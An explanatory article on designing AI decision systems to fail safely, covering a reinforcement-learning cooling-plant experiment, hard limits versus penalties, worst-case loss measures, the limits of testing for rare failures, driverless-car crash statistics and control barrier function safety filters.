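# Designing AI decision systems to fail safely: limits on actions, formal proofs and worst-case performance

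## What safe failure means for a system that learns

An AI decision system chooses actions, such as steering a car, running a cooling plant, approving a payment or calling a software tool. The term covers the learned model and the sensors, rules, software and people that turn the model's output into an effect on the world. The model will sometimes choose badly, and designing for safe failure means arranging the rest of the system so that a bad choice does little damage. Engineers developed many of the ideas for boilers, railways and bridges before computers existed, and have since adapted them to machine learning.

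### One cycle of a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision system in unusual detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran it on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, a cooling plant chills water and pumps it round the buildings. Normally a fixed list of rules switches the equipment on and off and sets target temperatures. In the experiment, most of those choices went to a learned policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to the action it proposes.

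Every five minutes the software reads the sensors and reduces them to 50 numbers, such as temperatures and flow rates. It then generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings that stays within 59 limits the engineers and facility managers wrote beforehand. Ten neural networks, which the team retrains daily on the plant's records, predict how much energy each candidate would use and how far 24 sensor readings would rise or fall. The software discards any candidate with a predicted reading beyond its limit. It usually takes the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, but one time in twenty it tries a promising alternative in order to learn.

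The proposal then passes through a guard-rail, which is any mechanism outside the model that limits what the model's output can cause. Here, the building's management system runs safety checks and can change the action before it reaches the pumps and chillers. If no candidate satisfies the limits, or if the plant breaks a limit by more than a tolerable amount, control returns to the old rules.

In three-month tests the learned policy and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days. The policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the sensor limits about as often as the rules did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly distinguishes these two field experiments from a broad, lasting rollout.

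### From error to harm

Engineers distinguish between failure, error, fault, hazard and harm, terms that everyday speech runs together. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. The US Navy glossary *MPHA Definitions Acronyms* (NAVFAC) defines a hazard as anything that causes danger to people or property. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as harm only when its severity passes some threshold, so a wrong medical diagnosis can count as harm but a badly compressed video frame does not.

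Suppose the networks underestimate how warm the water will get if the cooling towers slow down. This error may have no effect, because the software might have chosen the same action with a correct prediction. If the error does change the action, one of the 59 limits may exclude the new action, or the management system may alter it. If neither happens, the water warms beyond its limit and the plant has failed. Warm supply water to a clinic in August is a hazard. It becomes harm only if the old rules take over too late, the operators miss the problem and a room gets hot enough to hurt a patient.

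The filter on predicted sensor readings is much weaker than some of the other barriers because it relies on the same networks whose mistakes it would have to catch. One wrong prediction can lead the system to recommend a bad action and also let that action pass the filter. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) calls for barriers that do not depend on one another and gives the Titanic as a warning. Its builders trusted the watertight compartments and supplied lifeboats for only about half the people on board. The barriers in Google's data centres were more independent. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), software in the cloud checked each action against the operators' list of constraints, and the local control system then checked it against its own list.

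### Stopping, or carrying on with less

In a typical lift, springs press the brake shut and an electric current holds it open while the car moves. If the power fails, the brake closes, leaving the passengers stuck but unhurt. This design is fail-safe: when something breaks, the system goes to a harmless state, usually by stopping. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system more generally as one whose failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent. A failure is minor if the harm it does is about as large as the benefit correct service would have provided.

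An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so if one flight computer fails, others have to keep the aircraft flying until it lands, perhaps with fewer automatic functions. Engineers call this fail-operational. A self-driving car can stop, but it may first have to drive to a place where stopping is safe (its "minimal risk condition").

The cooling plant is more like the aircraft than the lift, because switching off the chillers would leave a clinic without cooling. The fallback is therefore the old rule-based controller, which keeps the building cool and loses only the energy savings. Gamble and Gao list a smooth transfer to this controller among their safety mechanisms, because a sudden change of settings could disturb the plant.

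### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

To certify conventional safety-critical software, engineers trace each written requirement to the code that implements it and test that code. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, so no line of code implements a requirement such as "start another chiller when the load rises". *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) concluded that the verification and certification methods of the time did not fit learned components, which essentially shut them out of safety-critical aerospace work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, control theory lets engineers guarantee a very low chance of failure in aircraft and cars, but machine learning has no comparable guarantee in situations nobody foresaw.

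Luo and colleagues trained networks on historical data from the old rules, which had chosen many of the same settings over and over. The networks had low average prediction error, the usual measure, but their predictions didn't depend on the actions, so they were close to useless for choosing actions. The team had to work out a few dozen relationships that ought to hold and test the networks against them. With a low load, for example, running one chiller should take less energy than running two. These tests are a sensible substitute for requirements, but they cover only the relationships someone thought of.

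Behaviour can also go wrong after testing. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The policy learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which gave exactly 45°F in the pipe. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight, the same setting would send out water 2°F too warm until the policy adjusted. More generally, Varshney writes that where the training data has no examples, a model's output depends entirely on assumptions built into the learning method.

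Cofer's team added safeguards around a neural network rather than fixing the defects in it. In their demonstration, the network helped an aircraft to taxi while separate monitors watched for unsafe behaviour, and the system stayed safe despite the network's defects. This approach is attractive because engineers can analyse the monitors and the overall architecture with established tools, even when those tools cannot analyse the network itself.

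### Hard boundaries and penalties

The standard mathematical description of a problem like the cooling plant is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. For the plant, the state is the 50 sensor numbers, the action is the 12 settings, and the reward $r_t$ is minus the energy used in five minutes. The best policy $\pi$ is the one that maximises

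$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Taken alone, this formula is an instruction to switch everything off, since no policy can beat zero energy. The designer therefore adds a safety property, a precise statement that something bad never happens: "the supply water never reads above 45°F". (The states that satisfy it now form the constraint set; those from which the system can go on satisfying it form the safe set.)

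One way to build in the property is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training whenever the water gets too warm. The policy can then still let the water get too warm if that saves enough energy. A hard boundary prevents this because the system enforces it on every action, whatever the model proposes.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use a small example to show that replacing a limit with a penalty can give the wrong answer whatever the penalty's weight. Let the loss be $\cos x$ and the danger $\sin x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, and let the limit on danger be 0.5. The right answer is $x=\pi/6$, where the danger is exactly 0.5 and the loss about 0.87. The penalty version drops the limit and minimises $\cos x + c\sin x$, where $c$ is the penalty weight. This curve bulges upward in the middle, so its lowest point is always at one end. Any $c$ below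 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, with a danger of 1, twice the limit. Any $c$ above 1 gives $x=0$, with no danger but a needlessly high loss of 1.

In better-behaved problems, a suitable penalty weight exists, but someone has to find it. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, and finding the right penalty took seven training runs. Their last objection, which matters most for safety, is that lowering a penalty weight has the same effect as raising a stated limit but looks like routine tuning rather than a visible decision that others can challenge.

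One remedy is to build the limit into training, but a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. A hard limit therefore has to be enforced while the system runs. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a cooling study in which correcting actions after the policy had chosen them led to far fewer overheating violations than writing the limit into the reward. The version with corrected actions had also begun by imitating existing behaviour, which may explain part of the difference.

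Hard boundaries have a limitation of their own, which is that they work best on things the system controls directly. Luo and colleagues could guarantee their 59 limits on settings. They could not guarantee the 24 limits on sensor readings, which also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes the same pattern: limits on a controller's commands are typically hard, while limits on the resulting state may be soft, and some designs settle for meeting a limit with a stated probability. For the sensor readings, Luo and colleagues added a margin. If $\mu$ is the average prediction of the ten networks, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $u$ the limit, a candidate survives only if

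$$\mu + \sigma \le u.$$

If the limit is 45°F, a candidate with a prediction of 44.7°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F fails, because the prediction plus one standard deviation is 45.2°F. The margin helps when the ten networks disagree, but not when they all make the same mistake.

Limits can also be wrong. Some of the limits for the cooling plant conflicted, so at times no action was allowed, and others ruled out actions the old controller took routinely. The engineers had to go back to Trane and relax them.

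### Four older strategies

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety literature into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney applied all four to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes the hazard. An airship without hydrogen, for example, needs no equipment to stop hydrogen igniting. Varshney's equivalent in machine learning is a model that people can read and that uses only inputs that cause the outcome, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Luo and colleagues similarly kept 50 of 176 available measurements, sometimes accepting larger prediction errors to get networks that responded to the actions. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judged inherently safe AI to be far off. That was a fair judgement for the model itself,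 but a designer can still prevent a policy from misusing a control by withholding it.

Safety reserves are the spare strength in a bridge built for twice its expected load. Hansson's argument for them is that the calculations may be wrong, and no probability inside a calculation covers that. For machine learning, Varshney proposes choosing the model $h$ that minimises

$$\max_\theta\,[R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)],$$

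where $\theta$ stands for the unknown conditions of use, $R(h,\theta)$ is the model's expected loss under them, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest loss possible for someone who knew them in advance.

Fuses and the dead man's handle on a train are examples of safe failure. A machine learning model can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that handing over a case takes time, so when decisions take milliseconds, only an automatic stop works.

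Procedural safeguards include training, audits, warnings and staged launches. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, sets out a plan in which a learned controller first runs in simulation and on test hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where operators log its decisions without carrying them out. The controller takes live control only after these stages.

The US military standard *MIL-STD-882C* ranks ways to reduce risk in order of preference, with design for minimum risk first, then safety devices, then warning devices, and procedures and training last. Talk of AI "guardrails" tends to blur these ranks. *AI Guardrails* (2024), a University of York white paper, examines whether the popular notion is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI. The notion does seem too simple, because people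 use the same word for a valve that cannot open too far and for instructions telling a model to behave safely, though only the valve limits what a bad output can cause.

A designer can restrict what the cooling plant's control system may do by tightening its limits or withholding a control. The designer can also improve what can be proved about the system. The limits on settings hold because the software checks every candidate against them, but the limits on sensor readings hold only if the predictions are right. The remaining concern is worst-case performance, because Luo and colleagues report how well the policy kept to each sensor limit on average over an experiment, which doesn't show how warm the water got in the worst hour.

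## Why average performance is not enough

Suppose two policies each keep the supply water in a clinic's cooling plant at 44°F on average over a summer. One holds it between 43°F and 45°F throughout. The other usually runs slightly cooler but lets the water reach 60°F one August afternoon, when the clinic needs cooling most. The second policy is worse, even though its average is the same. To compare policies like these, an engineer needs a rule that turns many possible losses into one score, and the choice of rule can change which policy ranks higher.

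### Four scores for two policies

Imagine a company whose software approves payments of \$5,000. One payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the company never gets that money back. Policy A approves everything, so the company loses \$5,000 on one payment in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. Policy B sends every payment to a clerk, who catches every fraud and spends \$10 worth of time on each payment, so B always costs the company \$10 per payment.

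The usual score is expected loss, the average weighted by probability. If case $i$ has probability $p_i$, and policy $\pi$ loses $L(\pi,i)$ in that case, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\pi)]=\sum_i p_i\,L(\pi,i).$$

A's expected loss is 0.001 × \$5,000, or \$5, and B's is \$10, so A is better on average. The standard objective for a Markov decision process is also an expectation, so ordinary training would favour A.

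Worst-case loss leaves out the probabilities and counts only the largest loss. Choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad is called minimax:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_i\,L(\pi,i).$$

A can lose \$5,000 and B can lose only \$10, so B wins.

Minimax regret compares each loss with the best result that any available policy would have achieved in the same case:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_i\,\Big[L(\pi,i)-\min_{\pi'}L(\pi',i)\Big].$$

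On an honest payment, B has a regret of \$10, because approving the payment unchecked would have cost nothing. On a fraudulent one, A has a regret of \$4,990. B wins again, but the result changes if caution is expensive. If the clerk cost \$4,900 per payment, minimax would still favour B, since \$4,900 is less than \$5,000. Minimax regret would favour A, whose largest regret would now be \$100 against B's \$4,900. (Varshney's formula for a safety reserve is minimax regret, with unknown conditions of use in place of the cases here.)

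Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst given fraction of cases. Take 100,000 payments and a fraction of 1%. Under A, the worst 1,000 payments include the 100 frauds and 900 honest payments that cost nothing, so the average is \$500. Under B it is \$10. For a fraction $\alpha$, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_c\left\{c+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

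Here $c$ is a threshold, and the second term measures how far losses exceed it. For A the best threshold is zero, which gives 5/0.01 = 500 as before. (Some writers call this CVaR at 99% rather than 1%.)

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the expected loss, and a small enough $\alpha$ gives the worst case, so the designer can choose anything in between. The choice hardly matters in this example. A's CVaR is $5/\alpha$, up to a maximum of \$5,000, so A beats B only if the company averages over more than the worst half of its cases.

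### Many copies of one policy

Suppose that 10,000 branches of the company each use A to decide one payment a day. If the frauds are independent, about ten branches lose money on a typical day, and the total loss is about \$50,000. The average loss over the worst 1% of days is about \$97,000, slightly less than the \$100,000 that 10,000 copies of B would cost every day, so here A is better than B on CVaR as well as on the mean.

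Suppose instead that the copies share a flaw that lets a certain kind of forged invoice through, and on one day in 1,000 a gang sends one to every branch. Each copy still fails in one case in 1,000, and the expected total is still \$50,000 a day. But the company now loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and \$50 million on the other. CVaR at 1% rises to \$5 million. Testing a single copy cannot reveal the difference, because its record looks the same either way.

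Copies of a learned model have identical weights, so a designer should expect them to share flaws. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymo taxis entered the same construction closure on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. Waymo later recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles because of problems with closed lanes, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026).

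Running different versions of a program protects against failure less than one might hope. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if failures were independent.

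This matters because engineers sometimes run three versions and take a majority vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about $3p^2$, or 3 in a trillion. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be hundreds of thousands of times higher. (The same problem arises when engineers stack several safety layers.)

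Testing also cannot easily show that versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If the team then assumed independence, its estimate of the risk would be about 300 times too low.

### What testing can show about rare failures

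If the company tries policy A on 1,000 payments, it has a 37% chance of seeing no fraud. It would then estimate A's loss as zero on all four scores. So even the average is hard to measure when it depends on rare, expensive events.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives a safer reading of a clean record. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

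$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean payments, the fraud rate could still be 0.3%, and A's expected loss could be \$15. The company hasn't yet shown that A beats B, even on average. It would need about 1,500 clean payments to bring the upper limit down to \$10.

Testing fifteen hundred payments is easy, but many safety targets are far stricter. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about one event in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one machine.

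Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating the improvement may not save enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after testers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

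Systems that decide rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for Butler and Finelli's target falls to 1.3 years. They caution that someone must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. For a learned model, the team would also need realistic test cases, and millions of slight variations on the same few situations would not be enough.

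The mathematics also holds only if the system stays the same. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks in their cooling plants every day, so strictly speaking, no version had more than a day's record. A team can carry over some confidence from one version to the next, but it has to argue that the change did no harm.

Testing is still useful because it finds common failures with little effort and can establish moderate reliability. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels can be justified scientifically. A claim of one failure in a billion hours needs another kind of support, such as a limit that the system enforces on every action or a proof about what the software can do.

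### The record of driverless cars

Cars are a useful test of these arguments because the crash rate of human drivers is already known. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human-driven ones. This figure again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

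That figure is a minimum, since real cars will eventually be involved in deaths. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are much more common, so detecting the same difference in injuries would take 161 million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less common. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo based the human figures on local police records, gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raised the injury count to allow for unreported crashes.

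Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found something similar in a smaller sample. They first removed minor bumps that an ordinary driver would not have reported, which left 22% of the crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than people over about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

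This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national average, about three people would die over 271 million miles. That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

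The overall figure also averages over large differences. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Collisions with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, and front-to-rear collisions by 48%. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars entered the construction closure, and combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who spoke to Sataua, warned that the current cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare. That is true, but the 82% therefore describes the programme's history better than it describes the latest release. It also cannot rule out a rare flaw that affects every car on the same day.

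### The case for the average

Waiting for better evidence also does harm. According to Kalra and Paddock, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013. If self-driving cars only 10% safer than human drivers had done all the driving, about 3,300 of those people would have lived. A requirement to rule out every serious flaw before allowing such cars on the road could cause more deaths than the flaws would.

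RAND researchers developed this argument with a model of how driverless cars might spread and improve. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) examines how policymakers should trade small short-term risks against larger gains later. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) gives the main result in its title. Part of the gain comes from developers using experience with cars already on the road to improve them.

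The argument is persuasive for cars because most crashes are separate events, and regulators can take a flawed fleet off the road before it does much of the harm it could. It is weaker where one error can do most of its damage before anyone reacts. It also depends on the early cars actually being safer, and a developer who has missed a rare flaw that the cars share will overestimate the benefit of launching.

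Worst-case rules can also forbid nearly all useful action. If a self-driving car had to allow for any pedestrian on the pavement stepping into the road at any moment, it could hardly drive down a city street. Designers avoid this by assuming limits on what other people will do, but then the safety guarantee holds only while people stay within those limits.

The result therefore depends heavily on which cases the designers count. Suppose they add a case in which the clerk in policy B takes a bribe and approves a forged payment of \$20,000 that the software would have rejected. B's worst case is now \$20,000 and A's is still \$5,000, so the minimax choice switches from B to A, however unlikely the bribe is.

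CVaR avoids that problem, because an extremely unlikely case adds little to the average. But it requires an estimate of how likely the bad cases are, which is hard to get from testing. After 1,000 clean payments, A's CVaR at 1% could be anything from zero to \$1,500.

### Which score to use

Expected loss is the right measure when losses are small, reversible and independent, and the system makes many decisions. A cooling policy that wastes some electricity for five minutes can make up for it later in the day, and the owner only cares about the total. Expected loss can also suit larger losses if an insurer can pool them. If frauds at 10,000 branches were independent, an insurer could cover each branch for little more than the average loss, but pooling would not help if every branch claimed on the same day.

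Comparing average costs is not enough when a single loss could bankrupt the company. Suppose the company has \$20 million in reserve, and its copies of A share the flaw that costs \$50 million. Each day without an attack, using A saves the \$100,000 that B would have cost. The company needs 300 such days to save enough to survive the loss, and there is a 26% chance that the attack comes first and bankrupts it, even though A costs less on average.

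Minimax is more suitable when harm is ruinous or irreversible, provided the designers can defend their list of cases and the protection is affordable. For example, if a clinic's cooling is at stake, no saving in electricity makes up for a patient's death from overheating, and the old controller can take over at modest cost. Minimax regret makes more sense when nobody can put probabilities on the conditions and too much caution would also do real damage, as when a company adapts a driverless taxi to a city with unfamiliar weather.

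CVaR suits losses that are serious but survivable, especially if many copies can fail together and there is enough data to estimate the bad cases. It is also useful as a limit alongside the average. The designer then looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\,\mathbb{E}[L(\pi)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L(\pi))\le d,$$

where $d$ is the largest acceptable average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Engineers can train a policy for this objective or use it to choose between finished ones.

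Suppose the company sets $d$ at \$100 for the worst 1% of payments and considers a policy C, which sends only the most suspicious fifth of payments to the clerk and catches 90% of the frauds. Its expected loss is \$2.50, made up of \$2 for the clerk and 50 cents for missed frauds, and its CVaR is about \$60. A breaks the limit. B and C both meet it, but B's average cost is four times C's, so C is the best choice. C can still lose \$5,000 on a single payment, which the company can afford if the missed frauds are independent. If one forged invoice could get past C in all 10,000 branches, the company would have to apply the limit to the total loss across the branches.

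## Filters that correct unsafe actions

If testing cannot show that a learned policy will almost never choose badly, engineers can use a safety filter to check every action before it takes effect. The filter passes safe actions unchanged and alters or replaces unsafe ones. It does not depend on how the policy works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can change the policy without repeating the safety analysis. That analysis depends on the filter's own model of the machine.

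### Clipping, rate limits and masks

The simplest filter clips a number to a range. If a car's acceleration $u$ has to stay between −5 and +2 m/s², the filter outputs

$$\min(2,\ \max(-5,\ u)).$$

If the upper limit is +2, the filter changes a proposal of +4 to +2 and leaves a proposal of −1 as it is. Some designers instead use a smooth curve, such as the hyperbolic tangent for a range from −1 to 1. This avoids a sharp corner at the limit but also changes values that were already acceptable. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.46.

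A rate limit restricts how much an action can differ from the previous one. If the acceleration may change by at most 10 m/s² per second and the filter runs ten times a second, each new value must be within 1 m/s² of the last.

When a model chooses from a list of actions, a filter can block the forbidden ones, which is called masking. Suppose payment software gives a probability of 0.7 to approving a payment, 0.2 to referring it to a clerk and 0.1 to rejecting it. If the company forbids automatic approval above \$10,000, the filter sets the probability of approval to zero for larger payments and rescales the other two to about 0.67 and 0.33. The software then cannot approve a large payment, whatever probability the model gave to approval.

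Engineers can check these filters easily because each rule depends only on the proposed action and perhaps a few known facts. The rules are not enough when safety depends on an action's consequences. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is harmless on an empty road but disastrous in front of a wall, so no fixed range of accelerations can keep a car safe.

### Why a limit on the present state is too weak

A designer might add a limit on the state, such as "the car never touches the wall". In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles per hour. It is still in the constraint set because it satisfies the limit, but it is outside the safe set because nothing can prevent the crash.

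The safe set is useful because it can be invariant, which means a car that starts inside it and follows a suitable controller never leaves. The constraint set is usually not invariant, because brakes and steering have only limited influence on the car's motion.

Suppose a car is $d=50$ m from a wall, moving towards it at $v=20$ m/s, and its brakes can slow it by up to $a=5$ m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)=400/10=40$ m. The margin is the distance left over:

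$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}=50-40=10\text{ m}.$$

The safe set is the set of states where $h$ is zero or more. If the car were 35 m from the wall at the same speed, it would still be in the constraint set, but $h$ would be −5 m and a crash would be certain.

The margin has to account for every limit on the machine, including those engineers add for comfort. Suppose the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² when it has to brake, and the rate limit above applies. The car then takes 0.7 seconds to reach full braking and needs 49.8 m to stop, so the rate limit uses up almost the whole margin.

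Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, simulated a small racing car near an obstacle and measured the share of states in which the car was not yet touching the obstacle but could no longer avoid hitting it. This share rose with speed, from 0.34% below 1 m/s to 4.37% above 4 m/s.

### The control barrier condition

A filter could simply require $h$ to be zero or more after the next step. With a perfect model this would prevent a crash, but the policy could keep accelerating until the margin was almost gone, and the filter would then have to brake at full force. A gentler rule limits how much of the margin each step may use up:

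$$h(\text{next})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}),\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, for example, a step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the short proof that this is enough. If $h_0$ is the margin at the start, the margin after one step is at least $(1-\gamma)h_0$, after two steps at least $(1-\gamma)^2h_0$, and after $k$ steps

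$$h_k\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)^k h_0\ \ge\ 0.$$

The lower bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. If every state in the safe set has an available action that meets the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 produces the last-moment rule again, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter act earlier.

Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds with $\gamma=0.1$, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². If the car's acceleration during the step is $u$, with negative values for braking, the next distance is $48-0.005u$ and the next speed is $20+0.1u$. The next margin is therefore

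$$h(\text{next})=(48-0.005u)-\frac{(20+0.1u)^2}{10}=8-0.405u-0.001u^2.$$

The condition requires a margin of at least 0.9 × 10 = 9 m. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave 7.2 m, and coasting would leave 8 m. The largest $u$ that leaves 9 m is about −2.5, so the filter replaces the proposed acceleration with braking at about 2.5 m/s². If the policy keeps proposing acceleration, the braking rises to 3.9 m/s² after one second, when the margin is 3.5 m.

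Full braking leaves the margin at exactly 10 m, because the formula for $h$ already assumes full braking. Full braking therefore meets the condition from any state in the safe set, so $h$ is a valid control barrier function.

A badly chosen $h$ can make the filter fail. If $h$ were the distance $d$ itself, the condition would let the car hold 20 m/s until it was about 20 m from the wall, but it needs 40 m to stop. Full braking at that point would change the distance at the next step by only 2.5 cm. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a natural problem in robotics, where controls often affect acceleration rather than position.

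The same 2026 paper describes "high-order" barrier functions, which extend the condition to such cases. In the car example, including the speed in $h$ solves the problem.

*Safety with Agency* (2025), on a filter for AI-assisted motorsports, explains that a barrier function generally protects a smaller set of states than the largest possible safe set. The barrier function makes corrections smoother, but excludes some states that the machine could have used safely.

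### When the brakes are weaker than the model

If the road is wet and the brakes can actually slow the car at only 3.5 m/s², the car needs 400/7, or about 57 m, to stop, but it has only 50 m. It is already outside its true safe set before the filter makes its first calculation, so the guarantee is false from the start.

The error is also hard to notice in time. For the first 0.6 seconds the filter calls for less than 3.5 m/s², which the brakes can deliver, so the car moves exactly as the model predicts. By the time the filter calls for more, it is too late, and the car hits the wall at about 8 m/s. (Full braking from the first moment would have reduced this only to about 7 m/s.)

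Delays can cause similar problems. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes delays from computing a correction and sending it to the machine. If a correction arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 2 m, a fifth of its original margin.

A robust filter leaves room for such errors. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, subtract an allowance $c$ from the predicted margin:

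$$h(\text{predicted})-c\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}).$$

If the prediction never exceeds the true value by more than $c$, the original condition holds in reality. In the first step of the car example, an allowance of 0.5 m raises the braking from 2.5 to 3.7 m/s². An allowance of more than 1 m rules out every action, because even full braking cannot raise the margin above 10 m.

Trakas and colleagues start with a large allowance for prediction error, which they assume is safe, and reduce it as evidence comes in. In their example, a smaller allowance is good enough if the error exceeds it on fewer than one step in ten. A running score starts at 1, rises by 5% after each step where the error stays within the smaller allowance, and falls by 45% after each step where it doesn't. The filter may consider the smaller allowance once the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never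 exceeds that allowance. This threshold limits the chance of accepting an allowance that was never good enough to 5%, even if the software checks the score after every step.

In a simulated maze, a robot with no allowance finished in 48.7 seconds on average, but its violation rate for the barrier condition was 24.9%. A violation means that the margin shrank too fast, which does not necessarily cause a collision. The largest allowance eliminated violations but raised the average time to 54.4 seconds. One version of the adaptive method took 51.3 seconds, with a violation rate of 7.4%.

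Past errors are a poor guide when the machine is about to do something new. Braking gently on the wet road would produce no errors, but it would also reveal nothing about hard braking. Trakas and colleagues therefore require a known bound on how much the risk can grow as the state and action change. For the car, setting this bound would require some knowledge of the brakes.

### The general filter

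Most machines have several controls, and many different corrections would be safe. The usual filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(x,u))\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x).$$

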